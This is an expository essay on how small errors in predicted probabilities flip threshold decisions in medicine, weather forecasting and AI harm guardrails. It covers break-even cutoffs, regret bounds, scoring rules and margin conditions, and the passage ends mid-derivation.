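# How small errors in predicted probabilities change the decisions made from them

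## From a predicted probability to a decision

A cutoff rule chooses between two actions according to whether a predicted probability is above or below a cutoff. Doctors use such rules to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill, road authorities to decide whether to send out gritting lorries on a cold evening, and lenders to decide whether to turn down an applicant who seems likely to default. Some proposals for safer AI systems also depend on a cutoff rule, with a program that estimates the chance that a proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

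Under a cutoff rule, an error in a predicted probability changes the decision only if it moves the prediction across the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1%, predicting 0.99% instead of 1.01% reverses the decision, but the much larger error of predicting 40% instead of 70% leaves it unchanged. The harm from the small error depends partly on why the cutoff was set at 1%.

### The break-even cutoff

Suppose an event may or may not happen, and someone has to choose whether to act against it, for example by treating a patient or gritting a road. The two actions and two outcomes make four combinations, each with a loss, which may be money, illness or anything else the decision-maker can put on a single scale. The usual rule in decision theory is to weight each action's possible losses by the probabilities of the outcomes, add them up, and take the action with the lower total. This total is the expected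 loss, and the action that minimises it is called the "Bayes action". *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains the Bayes action for this case of two states and two actions.

Only two differences among the four costs matter. Write a for the extra cost of acting when the event was never going to happen (a false alarm), and b for the extra cost of holding back when it does happen (a miss). If the event has probability p, acting carries an expected false-alarm cost of (1 − p) × a, and holding back carries an expected miss cost of p × b. These are equal when

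(1 − p) × a = p × b, that is, when **p = a / (a + b)**.

This value is the break-even cutoff, the probability at which acting and holding back have the same expected loss. Acting is the better choice only above it. Doubling the losses from both a miss and a false alarm doesn't change the cutoff, because it depends only on their ratio. The cutoff is one half when the two errors are equally bad, and it falls towards zero as misses get worse relative to false alarms.

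Pauker and Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with H as a and B as b. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) repeat a set of values for colorectal cancer: −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for one caught early, −1 for a needless procedure with its risk of bleeding or perforation, and 0 for a healthy person left alone. Catching a cancer early therefore gains 89 and a needless procedure loses 1, which puts the cutoff at 1/90, or about 1.1%. Conversely, a doctor whose cutoff is 5% has in effect judged the benefit to the sick to be 19 times the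 harm to the healthy. Cutoffs vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

The formula requires the probability and the costs to be separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how this fails for a patient who has had one blood clot and may have another. The new clot is both the disease whose probability the doctor estimates and the harm that treatment should prevent, so the formula counts it twice. They instead treat the patient's predisposition as certain and apply the cutoff to the risk of a new clot. The cutoff is the harm from treatment divided by the fraction of clots that treatment prevents. For illustration, suppose the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and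 prevents 80% of new clots. The cutoff is then 2.5% for a patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot, and 5% for one who minds it twice as much. Two people with the same disease and the same test results can therefore correctly have different break-even cutoffs.

Weather forecasters know the rule as the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. In the paper's example, a road authority can pay C to protect a road from ice, or leave it unprotected and lose L if ice forms. Protection pays when the probability of ice exceeds C/L. This threshold equals a / (a + b), because the authority pays C for protection whether or not ice forms. A false alarm therefore costs a = C, and a miss costs b = L − C more than protection would have. If overtime for the road crews costs $4,000 and an untreated road would cost $1 million, the authority should act when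 the probability of ice exceeds 0.4%. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) notes that studies of what forecasts are worth still rely on tasks of this simple form.

### Cutoffs that someone else chose

The cutoff in use need not be the break-even cutoff. A law, a guideline or a software designer can set one cutoff for everybody, even when the consequences of a decision are quite different for different people. Such an imposed cutoff may not match anyone's break-even cutoff. For blood clots, many guidelines count a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues remark that it is unclear how anyone calculated these figures.

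Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, model the forecaster and the user separately. The forecaster issues a warning whenever the forecast probability exceeds some level, and the user, who has her own cost-loss ratio, heeds a certain fraction of the warnings. In the simplest case, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the fraction she heeds does not depend on the warning level. Setting the derivative of her average cost to zero then shows, as expected, that the best warning level for her is her own cost-loss ratio. But a public forecaster has many users, and a single warning level can be right for only one value of the ratio. Users with other ratios get warnings at a probability that is too low or too high for them.

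### Distortion, flips, regret and influence

The formula needs the *reference probability* p, which an undistorted predictor would have given, but the decision-maker normally sees a *predicted probability* q from a doctor, a model or a program. The reference probability can be the true frequency, meaning the share of cases like this one in which the event happens. This definition suits medicine and weather, where long records exist. It can also be the ideal Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained from a starting set of beliefs (the prior) and the available data by applying Bayes' rule without error. The two can differ widely, because a correct calculation from limited data may still give a probability far from the true frequency. In the guardrail examples below, p is the posterior.

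The *distortion* on a query is the gap between q and p. A *flip* occurs when q leads to a different decision than p would have. This requires p and q to lie on opposite sides of the cutoff, so we can infer little from the size of the distortion alone about whether a flip will occur.

*Regret* is the expected loss to the decision-maker, by her own costs, from acting on q instead of p. (Rothblum and Yona use the word slightly differently, for the amount by which one cutoff does worse than another with the same predictor. Here the cutoff is fixed and the prediction changes.) *Influence* is broader, and means how much a distortion changes decisions and outcomes, whoever gains or loses. Suppose a lender's cutoff is at her break-even point, and an applicant's risk is almost exactly at that cutoff. Lending and refusing cost the lender about the same, so she loses almost nothing if a distortion of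 a hundredth of a percentage point makes her refuse the loan. The distortion causes very little regret but has a good deal of influence, because the applicant may lose a house.

Over many queries, people commonly judge a predictor by its *log loss*. The penalty is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. On average the penalty is smallest for a predictor that reports p itself, and whatever a distorted one incurs beyond that is its *excess log loss*, ε. For a single query the expected excess is

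p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

How much an error of half a percentage point adds to expected log loss depends on the true probability p. Reporting 0.5% when p is 1% adds about 0.0019 nats, roughly forty times as much as the 0.00005 nats added by reporting 49.5% when p is 50%. The formula has no decision cutoff, so log loss doesn't depend on whether an error changes a decision.

A predictor is perfectly *calibrated* if, among all the cases that receive the prediction q, a fraction q turn out positive. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between q and the actual fraction, with each prediction value weighted by how many cases receive it. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap at any value. Rothblum and Yona explain that with perfect calibration, a decision-maker does best to apply her break-even cutoff directly to the predictions. However, this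 is only the best she can do knowing q alone, and q may carry very little information. For example, if 1% of all requests to a system are harmful, a program that predicts 1% for every request is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A guardrail with a 1% cutoff

One example with invented but simple numbers makes these quantities easier to compare. A *guardrail* is a check that blocks a proposed action when its predicted probability of harm exceeds a cutoff. Suppose one screens a million requests. Wrongly blocking a harmless request costs 1 unit, letting a harmful one through costs 99, and correct decisions cost nothing. The break-even cutoff is then

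t = 1 / (1 + 99) = 1%.

A request with a 0.5% chance of harm has an expected loss of 0.495 if the guardrail allows it and 0.995 if the guardrail blocks it, so the guardrail should allow it. At 2%, the expected loss is 1.98 for allowing the request and 0.98 for blocking it, so the guardrail should block it. At exactly 1%, both are 0.99.

The effect of small errors also depends on how many requests have probabilities near the cutoff. Suppose 0.5% of all requests fall in each 0.1-percentage-point band there, so that 5,000 have a reference probability between 0.9% and 1.0% and another 5,000 between 1.0% and 1.1%. The density is then 0.005 / 0.001 = 5 per unit of probability, five times what it would be if requests were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

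### The Scientist AI guardrail

Guardrails of this kind are central to Scientist AI, a design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes as an alternative to AI agents with goals of their own. It is built around a predictor that estimates how probable statements are, including statements about what an action would cause. When used as a guardrail for another AI system, the predictor estimates the chance that a proposed action leads to harm. If the estimate crosses a specified cutoff, the guardrail raises a warning that can block the action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an everyday example in which an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the surrounding software compares the predictions with preset safety limits before anything runs.

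An earlier version of this idea appears in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which also tests several rejection cutoffs in an experiment. The paper uses the probability of harm under the true theory of the world as its reference. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the paper seeks an upper bound on that probability using theories that are both plausible and pessimistic.

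The most detailed version comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that a system trained to imitate people or win approval from human raters may pick up goals that no designer specified, and they try to prevent this in two ways. First, the training data mostly record that somebody claimed something, rather than presenting the claim as fact, so a person's stated wishes become evidence to explain rather than a pattern to copy. Second, training uses a fixed body of data and never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. The training target is the Bayesian posterior given those data. Anything resembling action happens in ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, which includes the guardrail.

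In this version the cutoff applies to the *excess log-odds* of harm over abstaining, rather than to the probability of harm itself. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1% therefore means odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of about −4.6. Adding ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds doubles the odds, whatever their starting value. The predictor estimates the log-odds of a designated harmful event twice, first assuming that the system releases its answer and then assuming that it withholds it. The guardrail subtracts the second estimate from the first, counts a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if the result reaches a threshold α. The designers choose α and a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment, since many releases that each stay under α could still add up to a serious risk.

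Comparing with abstention keeps the guardrail from blocking an answer merely because harm was already likely. But it also makes α, in almost every case, an imposed cutoff rather than one derived from the losses at stake. If α is ln 2, an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million reaches the cutoff, and so does one that raises it from 10% to about 18%, an increase of about 8 percentage points. For someone who loses a fixed amount whenever the system withholds an answer and a much larger fixed amount if the harm occurs, the break-even point is a fixed difference between the probabilities of harm with and without the answer, equal to the first loss divided by the second. A fixed α can match that difference at no more than two background levels of risk, because the difference it allows is tiny when harm is very unlikely, grows as the background risk rises,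 and shrinks again as harm becomes nearly certain. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the cutoff needs a separate analysis where withholding an answer carries its own risk, as it might in an emergency.

They also acknowledge the gap between q and p. Exact posteriors usually can't be computed, and the accuracy claims hold in the limit of increasing computation. Even in that limit, the predictor may be wrong about whether a posterior is below a given bound when the posterior exactly equals the bound. Their safety theorem concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors and excludes harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Any guardrail on a real machine will make such mistakes, and those that move a prediction across the cutoff are flips.

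## What one flipped decision costs

Suppose the guardrail's predictor outputs a 0.9% chance of harm for a request whose reference probability is 1.1%. The cutoff is 1%, so the guardrail allows a request that it should have blocked. The expected loss is 0.011 × 99 = 1.089 units from allowing the request and 0.989 × 1 = 0.989 units from blocking it. The flipped decision therefore adds 0.1 unit of expected loss, a tenth of the loss from wrongly blocking one harmless request.

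The same subtraction works for any pair of costs. With a for a false alarm and b for a miss, holding back costs more than acting by

p × b − (1 − p) × a = (a + b) × p − a = (a + b) × (p − t),

because the break-even cutoff t is a / (a + b). If p is below t, the result is negative and acting is the more expensive choice by the same amount. Either way,

**regret from a flip = (a + b) × |p − t|.**

Since p and q lie on opposite sides of t, the distance from p to t can't exceed the distance from p to q. The regret is therefore at most (a + b) times the distortion. In the example, the distortion is 0.2 percentage points and a + b = 100, so the regret could have been at most 0.2 unit. It was half that because t lay halfway between p and q.

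A flipped decision adds little expected loss when the reference probability is close to the 1% cutoff, because the two actions' expected losses are equal at the cutoff and nearly equal on either side of it. How far the prediction goes past the cutoff makes no difference. Reporting 0% for the same request would also add 0.1 unit, since the guardrail would still allow it. A flip adds a large expected loss only when the reference probability is far from the cutoff, which takes a large error in the prediction. For example, reporting 0.9% for a request with a 50% chance of harm adds 49 units.

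These expected losses are averages over many requests. Allowing 1,000 requests like the first one saves 1 unit on each of the 989 harmless ones and loses 99 units on each of the 11 harmful ones. The net loss is 100 units, or 0.1 per request.

### When a small error is expensive

The bound holds only if the cutoff in use is the decision-maker's break-even cutoff. Suppose company policy sets the guardrail's cutoff at 5% while the costs remain 1 and 99, so the break-even cutoff is still 1%. If a request has a 5.1% chance of harm but the predictor reports 4.9%, the guardrail lets it through. The distortion is again 0.2 percentage points, but the flip costs 100 × (0.051 − 0.01) = 4.1 units, because regret still depends on the distance between the true probability and 1%. If the predictor instead reports 5.1% for a request with a 4.9% chance of harm, the guardrail blocks it and saves 3.9 units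 compared with an accurate prediction under the same policy. A predictor that somewhat overstates risks could therefore serve this operator better than an accurate one.

Leaving out other people's losses has a similar effect. Suppose that when a harm is allowed, the operator loses 99 units and bystanders lose another 900. With the cutoff back at 1%, the operator's expected loss from the original flip from 1.1% to 0.9% is still only 0.1 unit, but the bystanders' expected loss is 0.011 × 900 = 9.9 units. So 99% of the expected loss falls on people the calculation left out. Including their losses would lower the break-even cutoff from 1% to 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%.

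The operator may also be wrong about its own costs. If an allowed harm really costs 199 units, the break-even cutoff is 0.5%, and the flip from 1.1% to 0.9% costs 200 × (0.011 − 0.005) = 1.2 units, twelve times the original figure. Even with perfect predictions, the guardrail would still allow a request with a 0.9% chance of harm, which costs 0.8 units more than blocking it.

An error in the costs can have the same effect on a decision as an error in the probability. The break-even rule compares the odds of harm with the ratio a / b, so understating b by half has the same effect as understating the odds by half. The statistician Herman Rubin pointed out more generally in 1987 that Bayesian decision theory uses probabilities and losses only through their product. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) takes this as a reason to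 test the losses for robustness as well as the probabilities. That seems fair, since decision-makers usually settle for convenient approximations to both, as *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* notes.

### The smallest change that alters the best action

A decision-maker may want to know how close she is to a flip before asking what it would cost. Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, derived an expression for how sensitive a choice is to the probabilities behind it. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors: A Reexamination*, outlined six ways to help someone who isn't satisfied with her own probability estimates. The one they examined most closely is to find the smallest change in the estimates that would make a different action best. If that change is larger than any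 error she thinks plausible, she can stop refining the estimates.

With two actions and one probability, the smallest change that flips the decision is the distance from the probability to the cutoff. Suppose the guardrail can also send a request to a human reviewer, with a loss of 0.4 unit for the reviewer's time. Reviewers let through roughly one harmful request in five, which adds an expected loss of 19 units if the request is harmful. The expected losses are then 99p for allowing, 0.4 + 19p for reviewing and 1 − p for blocking. Allowing is best when p is below 0.5%, reviewing between 0.5% and 3%, and blocking above 3%.

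For a request with a predicted probability of 1.5%, the losses are:

| Action | Expected loss at 1.5% | Change in the prediction that would make it best |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 0.685 | none |
| Block | 0.985 | up 1.5 percentage points, to 3% |
| Allow | 1.485 | down 1 percentage point, to 0.5% |

At the current estimate of 1.5%, blocking is the second-best of the three actions and allowing is the worst, but the smallest change in percentage points that flips the decision makes allowing best. Comparing expected losses at the current estimate is therefore not enough to find the nearest flip. Which flip is nearest also depends on how the change is measured. Allowing becomes best at 0.5%, which is 1 point away but requires a threefold error. Blocking becomes best at 3%, which is 1.5 points away but requires only a twofold error, so it is the nearer alternative for a predictor whose errors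 are mostly multiplicative. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the probabilities can change in many directions, and Fishburn and colleagues give an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest change that flips the decision.

A Bayesian network stores many conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a patient with pneumonia has a raised white-cell count, and combines them into the probability a doctor uses to make a decision. In *Sensitivity analysis for threshold decision making with Bayesian belief networks*, van der Gaag and Coupé (2000) showed how to compute the range over which a stored number can vary without changing the recommended decision. In an ordinary network, the output is a ratio of two linear functions of any one stored number, so it only rises or only falls as that number grows, and the range is a single interval.

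*Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2006) extends the method to networks that follow a patient from day to day. In these networks the same stored number enters the calculation many times, so the output can rise and then fall as that number increases, and the values that leave the decision unchanged may form several separate intervals. The paper's network diagnoses pneumonia in patients on ventilators. The doctor's rule was to withhold treatment below a probability of 12%, order a test between 12% and 64%, and treat above 64%. One patient's probability was 13.4%, calculated using a 0.7 chance of a raised white-cell count given pneumonia. If the true chance were below 0.676, the patient's probability would drop below 12% and the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. The researchers conclude that the decision is not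 very robust to this number. For another patient, a stored value of 0.2 could have been anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.43 without changing the decision.

A small error could change the first patient's decision, but the likely loss is small. At the 12% threshold, the doctor is by definition indifferent between testing and withholding treatment, so if the true probability is 11.9%, ordering the test is almost as good as not ordering it. The loss becomes serious only if the stored number is wrong by much more than 0.024, or if the doctor isn't really indifferent at 12%.

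### Flat maxima

Psychologists reached the same conclusion from experiments in which they paid people for correct answers. They hoped payment would make people choose the best cutoff, for example when judging which of two lights was brighter. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) show why this often fails. The curve of expected winnings is very flat around its maximum, so a person can use quite a bad cutoff and still earn nearly as much as possible. They remark that decision analysts had already rediscovered this, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

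The average payoff changes little near the best cutoff, t, because each decision flipped there loses little. Moving the cutoff from t to s reverses the decision for every case whose probability lies between them. The loss from each reversal ranges from almost nothing for cases near t to (a + b) × |s − t| for cases near s. If all probabilities are equally common, the average loss per case is (a + b) × (s − t)² / 2, so halving the error in the cutoff cuts the loss to a quarter. When the two kinds of correct answer earn equal rewards, the best cutoff is one half. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards calculate that any cutoff from 1/4 to 3/4 then loses no more than about 8% of the best possible winnings. Picking a new cutoff at random on every trial would lose at most 12%.

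But losing 8% of the winnings here means making a quarter more errors. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the best cutoff gives correct answers 75% of the time and a cutoff of 1/4 gives 68.75%, so the error rate rises from 25% to 31.25%. The flatness also depends on the two errors being equally bad. If the guardrail's requests were spread evenly across all probabilities of harm, raising its cutoff by the same 25 percentage points, from 1% to 26%, would raise the average loss per request from about 0.5 to 3.6 units. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concede that a small percentage of a very large stake is still a lot of money.

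Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, studied a problem with many more possible actions, the choice of a schedule for medical screening. Small changes to their model made a different schedule best, but the schedules' expected losses were so close that choosing the wrong one added little expected loss. They describe the problem as robust in its expected loss but not in its decision. This is reassuring for someone who cares only about the expected loss, but less so if the schedule matters for reasons the loss function leaves out.

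### Stable decision problems

Under the two-action bound, regret shrinks to zero as the distortion does. Kadane and Chuang (1978), in *Stable Decision Problems*, asked which decision problems have this property in general. They consider a person who can state her beliefs and losses only approximately. She chooses an action that is nearly best under the approximations, then bears its expected loss under her true beliefs and losses. The problem is *strongly stable* if her extra loss goes to zero in every case where the approximate and true beliefs converge to the same distribution, the approximate and true losses converge uniformly to the same function, and her choice gets ever closer to the best under the approximations.

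A decision problem is strongly stable, whatever the beliefs, if the losses have an upper limit and change continuously with the unknown quantity, at a rate that doesn't depend on the action. Estimating an unbounded quantity under squared-error loss is never stable. If a probability of 1/n is moved to the value n from elsewhere in a distribution with a finite mean and variance, the change in the distribution becomes negligible as n grows, but the mean still shifts by about 1. The best estimate under squared error is the mean, so the person's extra loss stays near 1 however small the moved probability becomes. Under absolute-error loss, the problem is strongly stable for any beliefs that give at least one estimate a finite expected loss.

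Two-action problems can also be unstable in this sense. Kadane and Chuang give an example in which the right action depends on whether an unknown quantity exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 50% chance that the load on a beam will be exactly 100 tonnes, and the beam fails under anything above 100. Moving that 50% to 100.001 tonnes barely changes her beliefs about the load, but it raises the probability of failure by 50 percentage points. The instability arises because she calculates the probability of failure from her beliefs about the load. If the error is instead a small one in the probability of failure itself, the regret is at most (a + b) × |p − q|, so it must be small. It stays small if there are also small errors in the costs, because they add at most their total to the bound.

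### Log loss as a sum over cutoffs

Log loss does not depend on any one user's cutoff, but the excess log loss on a query is a weighted sum of the flip costs at every cutoff the distortion crosses.

The excess is zero when q equals p, and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). Adding up this slope along the way from p to q gives

**excess log loss = ∫ |p − t| / (t(1 − t)) dt, for t running over all values between q and p.**

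Each t in the integral can be read as the break-even cutoff of a different user. The distortion flips a user's decision if her cutoff lies inside the interval, and she then loses |p − t| if her two error costs sum to 1. Users with cutoffs outside the interval lose nothing. Log loss weights each user by 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is about 101 for a cutoff of 1% and 4 for a cutoff of 50%. This is why it penalises errors in small probabilities so heavily. On the log-odds scale, all cutoffs have equal weight.

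This is a case of a more general result about *proper scoring rules*, under which reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the construction of such rules from single-cutoff losses back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts that Mark Schervish later showed that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of single-cutoff losses. His result assumes that each user's cutoff minimises her expected loss, so it doesn't cover users whose cutoffs are imposed on them. The Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, is another proper scoring rule. Its expected excess on a query is (q − p)², which equals the integral of 2|p − t| over the same cutoffs, so it weights all cutoffs equally on the ordinary probability scale.

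A user with only one cutoff needs only one point of the integral. In the terms of *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), her weighting is a single spike, while a smooth weighting represents a spectrum of uses. Log loss has a smooth weighting, so it can rank predictors quite differently than she would. For a request with a 1.1% chance of harm, reporting 0.9% and reporting 1.33% each add about 0.00021 nats to the expected log loss, but only the first flips the guardrail's decision. Reporting 40% when the chance is 70% adds 0.18 nats, nearly 900 times as much, without changing the decision.

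A small excess log loss on a query does limit her regret on it. The weight 1 / (t(1 − t)) is never below 4, so a flip at distance |p − t| from the cutoff requires an excess log loss of at least 2(p − t)² on that query. If the excess is ε, her regret is therefore at most (a + b) × √(ε/2). For the flip from 1.1% to 0.9%, this limit is about 1 unit, ten times the actual regret. How much a low average excess protects her also depends on how many of her cases lie near the cutoff.

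She could instead score the predictor only at her own cutoff. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such a score is proper but can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the cutoff. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probability assessments. Given assessments of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging them produces 0.55 and multiplying their odds produces 0.63. With a cutoff of 0.5, she would act on either result, so the score couldn't distinguish between them. With a cutoff of 0.6, she would act only on the second.

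A compromise is to score over a limited range of cutoffs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) does this by raising predictions below the range to its lower end and lowering predictions above it to its upper end. Reporting the true probability still gives the best expected score, though when that probability is outside the range, some other reports do equally well. For the guardrail, a range from 0.5% to 2% would cover moderate mistakes about how bad an allowed harm is, since the break-even cutoff is 0.5% if the harm counts as about 199 units and 2% if it counts as about 49. A predictor selected on this score alone might still report 3% for a request that is almost certain to do harm.

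## How many decisions a given error can flip

If the guardrail's predictor understates every probability of harm by 0.1 percentage points, it flips the decision on each request whose reference probability is between 1.0% and 1.1%. Near the cutoff, 0.5% of requests fall in each band of that width, so the error flips 5,000 decisions in a million. The same error would flip all million if every request had a probability of 1.05%, and none if no request lay between 1.0% and 1.1%. Counting flips therefore requires knowing roughly how many cases lie near the cutoff. It also matters a great deal which cases get the large errors, which an average over all cases doesn't show.

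### The margin condition

The guardrail uses a *plug-in rule*, which estimates a probability and then applies the cutoff as if the estimate were exact. The main alternative is to search directly for a decision rule that would have made few mistakes on past cases, without estimating probabilities. *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) studies how quickly plug-in rules improve with more data. Its reference probability p is the true frequency of the event among cases with the same features, but the bounds on flips and regret also hold when p is a posterior.

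They rely on a *margin condition*, which limits how many cases can lie near the cutoff t. For every distance s,

**the share of cases with 0 < |p − t| ≤ s is at most C × s^κ,**

where C is a constant and κ is the margin exponent. The preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, traces fast learning under this condition back to Mammen and Tsybakov in 1999.

Usually κ is 1, which means that cases are spread smoothly across the cutoff and halving the distance from it halves the number of cases within that distance. The guardrail's requests follow this pattern, with a density of 5 on each side of the cutoff, so the share within distance s is 10 × s, and C is 10. If κ is 2, cases thin out towards the cutoff, and halving the distance leaves only a quarter of them.

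When κ is 0, the condition imposes no restriction, because a share can never exceed 1. A large group of cases could then lie so close to the cutoff that even a very small s includes the whole group. The most favourable arrangement has no cases within some distance of the cutoff. Such a gap satisfies the condition for every κ, if C is large enough.

The condition excludes cases exactly at the cutoff, where a flip leaves the decision-maker no worse off. Any distortion toward the other decision, however small, flips such a case, and the bounds below don't count these flips.

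### Errors that never exceed a limit

Suppose the distortion is never larger than d. Only cases within d of the cutoff can then flip, and by the margin condition their share is at most C × d^κ. Each flip costs at most (a + b) × d. Multiplying the two gives

**average regret ≤ (a + b) × C × d^(1+κ).**

With κ = 1, halving the largest error d halves the bound on flips and quarters the bound on regret. The regret bound has two factors of d, one from the number of flips and one from the regret each flip adds.

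For the guardrail with d = 0.001, the limits are 10,000 flips and 1,000 units of regret per million requests. Of the requests within 0.001 of the cutoff, the uniform downward shift flips only the half above it, or 5,000. These are on average 0.05 percentage points from the cutoff, so the average flip adds 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 units of regret, for a total of 250 units.

### Errors that are small on average

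A limit on every error is hard to establish. Tests of a predictor usually give an average, such as the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error). Suppose we know only the root mean square error, and call it d.

To bound the flips, choose any distance s and split the cases there. Those within s of the cutoff have a share of at most C × s^κ, and in the worst case all of them flip. A case further away can flip only if its distortion is larger than s. Since the mean squared distortion is d², the share of cases with a distortion that large is at most d²/s². The total share of flips is thus at most

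C × s^κ + d²/s².

A small s makes the first term small and the second large. They are of the same order when s is about d^(2/(2+κ)), and substituting this gives

**flips of order d^(2κ/(2+κ)).**

The same split works for regret. Flips within s cost at most (a + b) × s each, which adds up to (a + b) × C × s^(1+κ). A flip further away costs at most (a + b) times its distortion. Since that distortion is larger than s, it is smaller than its own square divided by s, so these flips add at most (a + b) × d²/s. The same choice of s gives

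**regret of order d^(2(1+κ)/(2+κ)).**

Audibert and Tsybakov prove the regret bound with a slightly different inequality, and the bound on flips follows from a second lemma in the same paper. With κ = 1, flips are of order d^(2/3) and regret is of order d^(4/3). For small d, these are much larger than the d and d² that apply when no error exceeds d.

It comes from the possibility that the distortion is concentrated on cases near the cutoff. To see how bad this can get, give the guardrail a root-mean-square distortion of 0.001 and place it where it does most harm. Flipping a request at distance u from the cutoff takes a distortion only just larger than u, and adds about u² to the sum of squares. The nearest requests are therefore the cheapest to flip. They are also the ones that add most regret for a given amount of squared distortion, because their regret is 100 × u, and u divided by u² is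 largest when u is small. So the worst pattern flips everything within some distance s on both sides and leaves all other predictions exact. Its mean square is

5 × ∫ u² du, for u from −s to s, which equals 10s³/3.

Setting this equal to 0.001² gives s³ = 0.0000003, so s is about 0.0067. All requests between 0.33% and 1.67% flip, assuming the density stays at 5 over this range. Their share is 10 × 0.0067, or about 67,000 requests in a million. The regret per flipped request ranges from 0 to 0.67 unit and averages about 0.335, so total regret is about 22,400 units, equivalent to about 226 allowed harms.

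| Root-mean-square distortion | Where the distortion falls | Flips per million | Regret in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | equally on every request | 5,000 | 250 |
| 0.1 percentage points | only near the cutoff | 67,000 | 22,400 |
| 0.01 percentage points | equally on every request | 500 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 percentage points | only near the cutoff | 14,400 | 1,040 |

A tenfold improvement in the predictor makes the uniform shift 100 times cheaper, but the concentrated distortion only about 22 times cheaper.

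Random errors cause the same average loss as a uniform shift with the same mean square, as long as they are unrelated to the reference probability and the density of requests is flat as far as the errors reach. An error of size e flips a share 5 × e of requests, with an average loss of 100 × e/2 per flip, or 250 × e² per request. Averaged over all the errors, the loss is 250 times their mean square, which is 250 units per million requests, whatever the shape of their distribution. The number of flips can be lower than for the shift but not higher, and is about 4,000 per million requests if the errors follow a bell curve.

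An empty gap around the threshold protects only partly against concentrated errors. If the guardrail received no requests between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the density outside that range stayed at 5, no error under half a percentage point could flip a decision. But a root-mean-square distortion of 0.1 percentage points, all of it on the requests closest to the gap, could still flip about 25,000 decisions and add about 15,800 units of regret. That is well under half as many flips as without the gap, but 70% of the regret, because each flip now adds at least half a unit.

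Low log loss doesn't rule this out either. The pattern that flips 67,000 requests has an average excess log loss of only about 0.00005 nats. Low log loss does limit regret. The excess on a query is at least twice the squared distortion, so an average excess of ε means a root-mean-square distortion of at most √(ε/2). When κ is 1, regret is then at most of order ε^(2/3), a tighter bound than the √ε that holds with no margin condition.

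### Cutoffs other than one half

Audibert and Tsybakov state their results for a cutoff of one half, where the two kinds of error are equally bad. Their regret from a flip is |2p − 1|, which is (a + b) × |p − t| with a and b both equal to 1. The derivations above assume only that a flip puts p and q on opposite sides of the cutoff, so they hold for any t. The margin condition must then describe the cases near t, because a population with no cases near 50% may still have many near 1%.

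Using a cutoff other than the break-even one changes the result much more, because the loss from a flip right beside it is roughly constant and doesn't shrink with the distortion. Regret then falls only as fast as the number of flips, like d^κ instead of d^(1+κ). If company policy sets the guardrail's cutoff at 5% and the density of requests there is the same, the downward shift of 0.1 percentage points still flips 5,000 decisions, but each flip now adds about 4.05 units of loss, for a total of 20,250 units instead of 250. An upward shift would reduce the loss by nearly as much.

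### Errors in a predictor learned from data

Ordinary statistical error differs from the concentrated pattern, which is a worst case. In many methods, the chance of an error more than a few times the typical error d falls exponentially with the square of the error. Audibert and Tsybakov show that regret is then of order d^(1+κ), just as if no error exceeded d. They divide the cases into bands, each twice as far from the cutoff as the last. From one band to the next, the limit on the number of cases grows by a factor of 2^κ and the regret from each flip doubles, but the chance of an error large enough to cause a flip drops so sharply that nearly all the regret comes from the closest bands.

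This gives a rate of learning. Suppose the predictor learns from n past cases, each described by D features, and the probability varies smoothly with the features. The smoothness is β, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the curve. If the training cases are also spread over the whole range of features without thin patches, a suitable plug-in rule has regret of order

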